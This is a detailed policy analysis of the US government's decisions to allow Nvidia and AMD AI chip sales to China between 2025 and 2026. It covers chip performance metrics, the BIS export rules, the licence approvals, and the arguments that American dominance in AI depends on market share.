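# AI chip sales to China as a test of the US AI dominance doctrine

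## The chips, the export controls and the doctrine of AI dominance

Since January 2025 the United States government has described leadership in artificial intelligence (AI) as decisive for national power, with China as its main rival. It has also allowed Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, to sell two of them to Chinese buyers. The first was the H20, which Nvidia had deliberately weakened for the Chinese market, and the second was the much stronger H200. Companies train and run AI systems on these chips, and supply has not kept up with demand. A government that expects AI to decide the balance of power seems to have good reason to keep the chips from its main rival. Critics of the sales conclude that officials do not believe what they say about AI, or have not thought it through. Officials reply that selling American chips helps the country stay ahead.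 By early December 2026 Nvidia had stopped its licensed shipments and Congress was considering its own limits. On 3 December senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the smuggling of chips into China, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and running it means multiplying and adding them repeatedly. An ordinary processor works quickly through a few streams of instructions, while an AI chip performs thousands of multiplications at once, which suits this work much better. Nvidia's chips started out as graphics processors for computer games. According to ABC News, researchers at the University of Toronto used them in 2012 to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what is in a photograph, and Nvidia then shifted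 its investment towards AI.

"Compute" usually means the computing power available for AI, measured in operations per second or total operations performed. A company can rent it instead of owning it, and a hearing charter from the House Science Committee (2026) counted remote access to specialised chips as compute, along with the chips themselves. Remote access complicates export control because customs officers can stop a shipment of chips but not a rented connection to a data centre abroad.

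Training sets a model's parameters. The developer repeatedly feeds the model text, compares its predictions with what actually comes next, and adjusts every parameter slightly. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of text. A model with 70 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Ten thousand H200s working at 40% of their rated speed would take about 18 days to do this, while ten thousand H20s would take about four months. The chips also have to exchange results continually, so the speed of the links between them matters too.

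Running a finished model, called inference, can be limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads data from memory, rather than by arithmetic speed. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. Suppose the same 70-billion-parameter model takes up one byte per parameter, or 70 gigabytes. The H200 can read 4,800 gigabytes a second, so it can write at most about 69 tokens a second for a single user. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, so its limit is about 57, even though its arithmetic runs at less than a sixth of the H200's speed. These are upper limits for a simple case. Operators serve many users at once so that each read of the parameters produces tokens for all of them, and arithmetic speed then starts to matter again.

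Developers now also train models through reinforcement learning, in which they have a model attempt problems many times and reward the good attempts. Much of this work is inference, or running the model, so a chip that is weak at conventional training but strong at inference can still help a developer build a better model.

### Total processing performance and the controls of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and administers export controls, needed a number for how strong a chip is. It settled on total processing performance (TPP):

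TPP = peak trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800 (989 × 16). A legal commentary in the National Law Review (2026) gives the exact value as 15,832. The formula includes bit length because chips multiply shorter numbers faster, so without it a chip's score would depend on which precision its maker quoted. On 8-bit numbers the H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second, twice as many, and 1,979 × 8 gives the same TPP. The formula does not include memory bandwidth, and Nvidia took advantage of that.

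The first broad controls came in October 2022. BIS required a licence to export a chip to China if it scored 4,800 or more on the measure that later became TPP and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. For most such exports BIS applied a presumption of denial, under which it refuses an application unless there is a special reason to grant it. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training, met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600. Nvidia responded with versions for China, the A800 and H800, in which it slowed the links to 400. This was legal, and Chinese companies could keep buying chips that calculated as fast as the American versions.

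In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and began controlling any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area, so that a company could not get the same power by buying more small chips. A lower band of restrictions began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips above a modest density. Nvidia designed the H20 to avoid these restrictions. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 2,368. Its performance density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 at which a chip with its TPP would have been restricted. Nvidia kept the fast links, which BIS no longer restricted, and gave the chip more memory bandwidth than the H100, the best chip it was then selling elsewhere in quantity. Nvidia's published specifications, and the TPP calculated from them, show how its designs changed.

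| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | about 2,000 | 600 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 (for China) | 989 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 (for China) | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 900 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 | 1,800 |

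The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20 but only a fifth more memory bandwidth. People who disagree about whether the H20 is feeble or dangerous are often relying on different measures.

In the 2023 rule, BIS also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 further countries, out of concern that chips would reach China through them. The rule barred unlicensed exports to third countries of chips "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. As the National Law Review commentary explains, BIS did not expressly state whether this covered a Chinese company that rented time on chips in someone else's data centre. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the leading importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there served Chinese customers. BIS did not return to the question of rented chips until November 2026.

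In December 2024, BIS restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips depend on. The restriction applied only to memory sold separately, so it did not cover the H20, which came with its memory already attached. Nvidia could keep selling the H20 without a licence until April 2025, when the new administration told the company that it needed one.

In January 2026, BIS moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, in which officials judge each application against stated conditions. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to a law firm's summary, Pillsbury's *Trump Administration Takes Several Trade Actions Targeting Advanced AI Semiconductors* (2026). The H200 is below both limits and the B200 is above both. BIS can still refuse an application, and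 the list of conditions is long, but the exporter no longer has to show why its sale should be an exception.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere, but relaxed that requirement to different degrees for three tiers of countries.

Eighteen close allies and partners, among them Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy chips with few restrictions. Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, faced a presumption of denial. Roughly 120 countries fell in between, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, Singapore and the Gulf monarchies, which thought of themselves as friends of the United States. BIS set a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027 for each middle-tier country,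 equivalent to just under 50,000 H100s at 15,832 TPP each.

The quota had exceptions. A customer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which the White House at the time described as "roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs" (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia makes), as quoted in the National Law Review commentary. Large cloud companies that met security standards could build beyond the national quotas if they kept most of their computing power in the United States or allied countries. An American company in this programme had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. The rule also controlled the parameters of the most powerful closed models, which a thief or a buyer could otherwise copy without moving any chips.

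This rule mainly governed third countries. China was already subject to a presumption of denial, which the rule left in place. The Biden administration wanted to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and allied countries, and to make diversion harder. Diversion is the movement of legally exported chips to a buyer or country not authorised to have them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called the rules on access to compute unprecedented and noted the backlash they provoked among allies (CNAS, 2025).

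The Trump administration rescinded the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it, but this did not open China to American chips. The controls of 2022 and 2023 stayed in force, and selling the H20 and H200 to China required separate decisions. A government could consistently drop quotas for Poland and India while keeping strict controls on China, provided it found another way to stop chips from being diverted to China or rented to Chinese companies. The China sales are therefore a more direct test of the doctrine than the repeal.

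### The doctrine in its own texts

In his first week back in office, President Trump issued an executive order making it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025). He used the short order mainly to remove his predecessor's AI policies and to order an action plan within 180 days. It defines artificial intelligence by reference to a statute but does not define dominance, and it does not mention China or chips.

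Vice President JD Vance supplied more content in Paris on 11 February 2025, at an international summit on AI. Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*, took their headline from his largest claim. He told the audience he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, and The Washington Times (2025) reported his line that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building, from power plants to chip factories. In the transcript, Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he promised two things that bear on chips. American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide, with the United States as the partner of choice for other countries. And the most powerful AI systems would be built in the United States, on chips designed and made there. (The second was a promise about the future, since a Taiwanese company, TSMC,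 then made nearly all of Nvidia's best chips.)

Vance also warned that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies and surveillance, and he said the administration would block such efforts. The American Bazaar reported his pledge to safeguard American AI and chip technologies from theft. The speech thus supported both selling abroad and guarding against adversaries. Vance did not yet have to choose between them, because he was addressing allies and possible customers.

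The fullest statement of the doctrine is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025. In its epigraph, Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Three officials signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, signing as national security adviser. They compared the AI race to the space race and wrote that the country with the "largest AI ecosystem" would set the world's standards for AI and become richer and militarily stronger as a result. Defenders of chip exports rely heavily on this claim, which is as much about size and adoption as about who has the most capable system.

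Opponents of the sales quote a later passage in the plan just as often. As reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), it calls advanced compute essential to the AI era because it enables both economic dynamism and new military capabilities. "Denying our foreign adversaries access to this resource" is therefore, it continues, a matter of geostrategic competition and national security. The passage does not name China, but Commerce Department regulations list it as a foreign adversary. The plan then recommends exploring the use of location checks on the chips themselves to make sure that they are not in countries of concern, working with the intelligence agencies to trace diversion, controlling the components of chip-making machines as well as the finished machines, and pressing allies not to supply what the United States withholds. The plan appeared in the same month that the administration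 agreed to let H20 sales to China resume.

On the day the plan was released, Trump also signed an order to promote exports of what the administration calls the American AI stack. *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), published in the Federal Register, lists the stack's five parts: hardware, along with data-centre storage, cloud services and networking; systems for preparing data; AI models; security measures; and applications for uses such as health care or farming. The order directs the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages for particular countries, and makes federal loans, guarantees and political risk insurance available to those selected. Trump's stated reason was that the United States must both lead in frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, and ensure that American technology and standards are "adopted worldwide".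 His other stated aim was to make other countries less dependent on the AI of America's adversaries. Every package must comply with US export controls, so the order itself gives no new permission to sell to China.

The White House set out its broader foreign policy on 4 December 2025 in the *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025). The document lists five core interests abroad, one of which is that US technology and standards, "particularly in AI, biotech, and quantum computing", should "drive the world forward". It also rejects "the ill-fated concept of global domination" for the United States itself, while insisting that the country must prevent others from dominating. This is in some tension with the Action Plan's talk of global dominance. The administration was probably rejecting the military and political burdens of domination while still wanting first place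 in technology. The strategy also seeks "peaceful commercial relations" with countries whose systems of government differ from that of the United States, which leaves more room for trade with China than the Action Plan does. Four days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China.

The latest full statement of the doctrine, the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), came out in August 2026 and is more cautious in tone. It sets three battlefield priorities: "clear technological superiority" under the sea, the same in space, and "competitive advantage" in military AI and autonomy. The goal for AI sounds weaker, although the wording may only reflect how fast the field is moving. Elsewhere, the strategy puts AI first in a list of technologies that could transform security, because approaching or reaching artificial general intelligence (roughly,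 AI that matches people across most mental work) could bring "fundamentally new opportunities and threats". It also classes the timing and security implications of such technologies as uncertain, which counts against reading the doctrine as a firm belief that AI will soon decide everything.

In that strategy, the White House also allowed for three ways of handling a technology: compete for advantage, deny advantage to adversaries, or accept mutual restraint where that serves American interests. Its examples of restraint are the long-standing ones of biological weapons, chemical weapons and weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and they do not include AI. Despite the chip sales, the government still speaks of denying advantage. When BIS announced its rule on remote access in November 2026, it promised that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements",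 as quoted in the National Law Review commentary.

### Three things that dominance can mean

None of these texts defines dominance in a measurable way, and officials use the word to mean at least three different things. Much of the dispute over chips arises because people switch between these meanings.

Dominance can mean having the most capable models. The Action Plan's statement that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world" and Vance's promise to build the strongest systems at home both reflect this meaning. It can be checked by comparing the best American and Chinese models on the same tests, and a chip sale would matter if it let Chinese developers close the gap.

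Dominance can also mean having the most compute. A country with more chips can train larger models, run more copies of them and try more experiments, so compute is partly a means to better models. It is also valuable in itself, because an army or an economy that uses AI widely needs chips to run it. The passage on denying adversaries access to compute fits this meaning of dominance. Dominance in this sense depends on how much compute America has relative to China, so a sale to China weakens it by lowering America's share of the total, even if American data centres are unaffected.

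In the remaining sense, dominance means holding the largest share of the world market, with American chips in the data centres, American models running on them, and other countries' engineers trained to use both. The phrases "largest AI ecosystem" and "gold standard" and the export order all suggest this meaning. But the American share can differ from one layer of the stack to the next. For example, a Chinese company that buys Nvidia chips to run Chinese models has adopted only the American hardware.

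America's share of the chip market, its share of the world's compute and its lead in models can move in opposite directions. Suppose Nvidia sells 10,000 H200s, about 158 million TPP, to a Chinese internet company that would otherwise have bought weaker domestic chips or none. America's share of the chip market rises. Its share of the world's compute falls, or at best stays the same if the domestic chips would have supplied just as much. The effect on its lead in models depends on whether the buyer uses the chips to train new models or to run a shopping assistant, and on what Nvidia does with the extra revenue. Officials could therefore cite the Action Plan to call the sale either a gain or a loss for American dominance.

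The plan offers a way to reconcile these aims by treating countries differently. It calls for exporting the full stack "to all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" and, in the same part of the document, for denying compute to adversaries. Under that division, the market-share sense of dominance applies to allies and undecided countries, and the compute sense applies to China. A case for selling the H200 in China has to apply the market-share argument to the one large market where the plan called for denying compute.

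## What Washington allowed and refused, May 2025 to December 2026

The Trump administration began by tightening the controls on China. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, and told AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, that it needed one for a comparable chip, the MI308. *Chipmakers Confirm New US Export Licensing Approach, Consistent With US-China Framework Agreement* (2025), a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that BIS used "is informed" letters, private notices with which it can restrict a single manufacturer's products. BIS published no rule, and the H20 needed a licence even though it was still under the published thresholds.

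Nvidia had made the H20 for China and could not easily sell it elsewhere. It first estimated that it would lose $5.5 billion on stock and purchase commitments, and later booked $4.5 billion. It was also unable to ship H20s worth $2.5 billion, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted. Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China* gave the earlier $5.5 billion figure as Nvidia's write-off and put AMD's possible cost at about $800 million.

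A month later, in May 2025, the administration loosened the rules for most other countries. Its rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule began as an announcement that BIS would stop enforcing the rule's worldwide licence requirement. The law firm Covington (2026) found the requirement still in the regulations in January 2026. BIS did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, so exporters relied on a promise of non-enforcement for a year and a half.

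That promise excluded the groups of countries BIS had singled out in 2023, and any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the chips were going. BIS still required licences in both cases. A Polish data-centre company could buy H100s without a licence, but a Saudi company or the Polish subsidiary of a Chinese company still needed one.

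### From the H20 to the H200

In mid-July 2025 Nvidia announced that US officials had assured it they would approve licences for the H20, and AMD received the same assurance about the MI308. Hawkins (2025), in *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*, called this a dramatic reversal. Trump's negotiators had insisted throughout their trade talks with China that the H20 was not up for discussion, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent now acknowledged that the chip had been part of the talks. The companies still needed licences, but officials now planned to approve them.

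Ferreira's *TSMC Secures 300,000 H20 AI Chip Order* reports that the Commerce Department had still not issued the licences in late July, although Nvidia already held 600,000 to 700,000 H20s and had ordered 300,000 more. In August the two companies agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Beijing then blocked purchases of the H20, so the American permission had little effect.

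On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the H200 to approved customers in China and that the United States would take 25% of the proceeds. This went much further than allowing H20 sales because the H200 was the same product that American companies were buying. The same policy covered AMD's MI325X.

Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, including 100,000 built into larger "superchips", according to *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, a summary of Reuters' reporting that month by the Russian technology site ServerNews. Nvidia had set a price of about $27,000 each and asked TSMC to make more. It told Chinese customers that it hoped to send the first 40,000 to 80,000 chips by mid-February 2026 (tportal's *Nvidia do sredine veljače namjerava započeti s isporukama H200 čipova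 Kini*, also based on Reuters' reporting), but it missed that date by months.

### The rule of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned Trump's announcement into a rule five weeks later, and it took effect on 15 January 2026. Exporters that meet all of the rule's conditions get case-by-case review, while those that miss any of them face the old presumption of denial. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the bureau, defended the rule in BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), saying that sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

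The rule caps total processing performance (TPP) at 21,000 and memory bandwidth at 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 is well below both limits, while AMD's MI325X is close to them. By AMD's published figures, the MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of roughly 20,900, and has a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. BIS probably set the limits to admit the MI325X and nothing faster.

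Nvidia designed new chips for China after the controls of 2022 and 2023. BIS ruled out another one in the gap between the H200 and the ceilings by requiring that the chip already be on sale in the United States. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) takes this to mean on sale when the rule was published, which excludes any model designed later to fit under the ceilings. The exporter must also report how many units it has shipped to American customers and give the chip's detailed specifications.

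**The 50% cap.** An exporter's sales to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped of the same chip for use in the United States. BIS measures both sides in TPP:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP of the same chip shipped to US customers for use in the United States

Because the cap compares American and Chinese shipments of the same chip, it is in effect a limit on the number of units. If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to American customers, it may send 500,000 to China, which is a third of the combined total. American shipments count from the date the chip first went on sale, so the exporter can count several years of past sales toward new exports. As American customers move to newer chips, the allowance stops growing but does not shrink.

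Covington says the cap applies to chips exported "under the license", while Morgan Lewis says it applies to all of the exporter's shipments of that chip to China and Macau. Under Covington's reading, a company with several licences could stay within the cap on each one even if its total shipments of the chip exceeded it.

**American supply.** The exporter must show that it has enough chips to fill new and existing American orders without delay, and that making chips for China will not take up factory capacity needed to make similar or better chips for American users. This condition constrained Nvidia, whose Chinese orders were nearly three times its stock. Nvidia could sell the H200s it already had fairly easily, but making more would require capacity at TSMC, which also makes its Blackwell chips. BIS left it to exporters to show how TSMC would otherwise have used that capacity, which is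 hard for an outsider to check.

**Uses and users.** The exporter must affirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use. No party to the sale may be under the relevant US sanctions or on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American goods. These checks exclude only parties that have already been sanctioned or listed. At a House hearing in July 2026, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese company to its export control list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade, as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies, but BIS did not require that parties to the sale be absent from it.

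**Customer checks.** The Chinese recipient must have procedures for screening its own customers, so that a barred organisation cannot rent time on the chips. The exporter must describe the site's physical security and name any intended remote users who are based, or have a parent company, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. A recipient that rents out computing power may not give model weights (an AI model's trained parameters) to users the licence does not cover. BIS had long held that renting out computing power was not in itself an export. Morgan Lewis saw these conditions as a possible sign that the bureau was reconsidering, and in November BIS restricted remote access to chips outside China.

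**Testing.** Before export, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips perform as the application states. The laboratory must be located and headquartered in the United States and have no Chinese owner. Since TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, they must enter the United States for testing before going to China. Chips bound for China incur a 25% import tariff on entry, which Trump imposed the day before the rule took effect. The government uses this tariff to collect the 25% he had announced.

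BIS receives most of this evidence from the exporter, which has an interest in the sale. The main independent check is the laboratory test of the chip. There is no comparable check on who will use the chip, which is harder to verify.

### What stayed barred

Nvidia still could not sell its better chips to China. The B200 exceeds both ceilings, so applications to export it there still face a presumption of denial. Nvidia had asked for permission to sell advanced Blackwell chips in China, but the administration never agreed, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. By November 2026 the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips, the Rubin family. The administration was thus allowing Nvidia to sell China an older chip while American companies bought newer ones.

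Washington also kept control over where Chinese companies could put the chips. The relaxed policy covered only direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Resellers in third countries sending H200s on to China still faced a presumption of denial, as did anyone transferring them between Chinese companies. BIS would also refuse an application from a customer in Singapore with a Chinese parent, according to Morgan Lewis. A Chinese internet company could therefore seek H200s for a data centre in Shanghai more easily than for its own data centre in Singapore. This is odd for a policy meant to keep track of the chips, since American inspectors are more likely to be able to visit a site in Singapore. It does simplify BIS's task in one way, because Chinese companies cannot use the January rule to justify shipments to subsidiaries across South-East Asia.

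Some weaker chips fell outside the controls. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The report describes these cards as less powerful and compliant with the export rules. The figures for H200 licences and sales exclude them, so those figures cover only part of Nvidia's business with China.

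### The licences that BIS approved

Export licence applications are normally confidential. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the Commerce Department had given it a list of H200 applications, but he did not discuss its contents in public. On 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published records of the applications under a power the Export Control Reform Act gives the committee.

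The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) shows that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and that BIS approved more than 879,000, in records running from December 2025 to 11 May 2026. BIS had thus approved about a quarter of what the companies requested, which supports Nvidia's statement that it received "limited volumes". The number approved was still very large. Under the 50% cap, the companies could have shipped every approved chip only if they had also shipped about 1.76 million of the same models to American customers. BIS approved about three times as many chips for Tencent alone as the Diffusion Rule's quota, counted in H100s, would have allowed Poland through 2027.

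BIS allowed Tencent to buy 150,000 chips, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they requested, but Alibaba had sought about 950,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. The cut to Alibaba's request accounts for about a third of all the chips BIS had not approved by May.

Mast objected most to approvals for four buyers that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies: Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. They account for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total, and all four were on the list when he published the records. But only Tencent, which accounts for 150,000 chips (17% of the total), was on it when BIS approved the sales. Tencent had been listed since January 2025, so BIS knew its status. The Pentagon added the other three, which account for 122,000 chips, in February 2026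 but quickly withdrew that version of the list. BIS approved their purchases after the withdrawal and before the Pentagon restored them to the list in June. These approvals are still a concern, because the withdrawal gave BIS no new evidence about what the companies did.

BIS also approved buyers less well known than these four. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that The New York Times found the Commerce Department had cleared about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or assemble servers from them. Some had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. Mast's committee also alleged that Nvidia had proposed to sell through companies that might be smuggling fronts. The Commerce Department replied that it licensed H200s under the January rule, with what it called significant national security requirements.

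### Approved, sold and held in Hong Kong

A licence allows a sale, but the sale may never take place. The published figures on what happened after approval are hard to compare because they count different things. "Hopper" in the table is Nvidia's name for the generation of chips that includes the H100, H200 and H20.

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| By 11 May 2026 | about 880,000 | Nvidia and AMD chips that BIS had approved for sale |
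| May 2026 | none | H200s that Nvidia had delivered to approved buyers |
| July 2026 | "very few" | Chips exported so far, as reported from Kessler's testimony |
| Quarter to 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion | Nvidia's revenue from all licensed Hopper products sold to China |
| Autumn 2026 | about 600,000 | H200s stored in Hong Kong |
| Autumn 2026 | about 10,000 each | H200s that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained |

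The first three figures are consistent with each other. About ten companies had permission to buy by May but had received nothing, and shipments had only just begun when Kessler testified in July, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). His testimony is consistent with Nvidia's accounts for the quarter ending that month, in which H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue.

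Sales then rose. Financial Express (2026) cautions that the $2.4 billion includes every licensed Hopper product and that Nvidia did not say how much came from the H200. If all of it did, and buyers paid the $27,000 per chip reported the previous December, Nvidia sold about 89,000 H200s in the quarter. Large buyers may have negotiated a lower price, and at $20,000 each the total would be 120,000. Either total is consistent with several internet companies having obtained about 10,000 each.

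At $27,000 each, the 600,000 H200s stockpiled in Hong Kong would bring in about $16 billion, nearly seven times what Nvidia reported for the quarter. Earlier sales were too few to make up the difference, so most of these chips had not produced any revenue for Nvidia by 25 October.

The most likely explanation is that Nvidia had moved the chips close to its customers without completing the sale. A company generally records revenue when the buyer takes control of the goods, and a Chinese buyer would have little reason to accept H200s before Beijing allowed them in. The size of the stockpile also matches what Nvidia had in its warehouses in December 2025, excluding the superchips, though this may be a coincidence. Reuters relied on two unnamed people for the figure, Nvidia did not respond to its questions, and nobody has published a record of who owns the chips or which licences cover them.

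US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a chip shipped there from California counts against a US licence even though, for Beijing's purposes, it has yet to enter the mainland. If all 600,000 chips came under the licences approved by May, exporters had used about two thirds of the quantity allowed, though only a small fraction of the chips had reached the companies that wanted them. Most must also have left the United States after Kessler testified, or his "very few" was badly wrong.

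By then Beijing was limiting the trade more tightly than Washington was. Chinese officials had told companies in July that they could buy some H200s for training models, but total permissions might come to fewer than 200,000, according to a report in The Information cited by CNA. BIS had approved 880,000. Any estimate of how much the sales help Chinese developers should start from the tens of thousands of chips that have reached them and the 600,000 that could follow if Beijing relents. The number BIS approved better shows what the Trump administration was willing to sell. It is also more relevant to whether officials acted as their doctrine would suggest, since they could not count on Beijing to refuse.

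### Nvidia's halt

On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping licensed Hopper data centre products to China" and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason for halting shipments of chips that BIS had already approved, and Nvidia has not said whether the halt is temporary.

The announcement came during a scandal. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive on 12 November after acknowledging an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that US officials were investigating over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips. The New York Times had reported that American intelligence officials considered her a Chinese intelligence asset. Jensen Huang later told senators that he did not believe she was a spy. On 16 November, the day before Kress spoke, BIS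 issued its rule on remote access. Nvidia may have expected harsher treatment from Washington or seen little point in sending more chips to wait in Hong Kong, but both explanations are guesses.

Stopping cost Nvidia little, since the $2.4 billion was about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue for the quarter, and that revenue had more than doubled in a year. Kress's statement covered only licensed Hopper products, not the much larger orders for RTX graphics cards.

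Nvidia's board reinstated Huang by 23 November, after Trump and Vance pressed its directors to do so. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies to the Entity List. Huang had lobbied hardest for the China sales, but by 4 December Nvidia had not announced that it would resume shipping H200s. In his written testimony for a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to "comply fully". He also said that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. The January rule already applies this principle to the H200 through its 50% cap.

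The January rule was still in force in early December, so Nvidia could seek to resume sales under the same conditions unless BIS or Congress changed them. Members of Congress were trying to attach chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, with support from both the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. Lau and colleagues reported that one proposal, a revised AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. That bill and the Chip Security Act, another proposal for tighter export controls, had support in both parties when Huang testified, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Democrats had won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, and their leaders promised to investigate Nvidia and the administration's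 handling of the sales once the new Congress met in January.

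## The case for selling

Defenders of the sales make five main claims, though individual defenders do not always hold all five. A country gains power in AI when the rest of the world builds on its technology. Developers who learn Nvidia's software tend to stay with it. An American ban would leave the Chinese market to Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. Washington can sell older chips while withholding the newest. Foreign sales fund research in the United States.

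### Market share as the measure of winning

Sriram Krishnan, a venture capitalist who became the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, told a Politico conference on 16 September 2025 that winning the AI race comes down to market share, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025). Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) describes an interview the next day in which he repeated the point. He wanted most of the world to use American chips, models and applications, for both economic dominance and national security.

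Krishnan suggested measuring this by counting the tokens that AI models generate and the share that come from American technology. Axios called the idea aspirational, since nobody can easily count what Chinese systems produce. The measure would be hard to interpret even with good data. When a Chinese company runs a Chinese model on H200s, the tokens come from American hardware but a Chinese model. A token from a shopping assistant also counts as much as one from a system that designs weapons, so a country could lead the count with cheap, popular models while its rival had more capable ones.

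In his Senate testimony of 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang listed three principles: the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology; America should get the best chips first and in the largest numbers; and open models, which anyone can download and run, are important to American innovation. He had defended the first principle at more length two days earlier, in a statement to House committees that CBS News published as *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*. He argued that American infrastructure abroad helps American models and companies find customers there and gives the US government more say over who can use the most advanced technology.

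He compared AI with 5G mobile networks, where Huawei equipped much of the world and the United States had no comparable manufacturer. *Tokenpolitik*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares AI with an older technology, communications satellites, through which governments made other countries dependent on them.

Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, rejected Krishnan's measure when he opened the December hearing, saying that the race "is not simply about market share" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Huang answered in his House statement that national security must set the boundaries and that American companies should compete within them. He thus concedes that market share is not the only goal, but leaves open where the boundaries should be.

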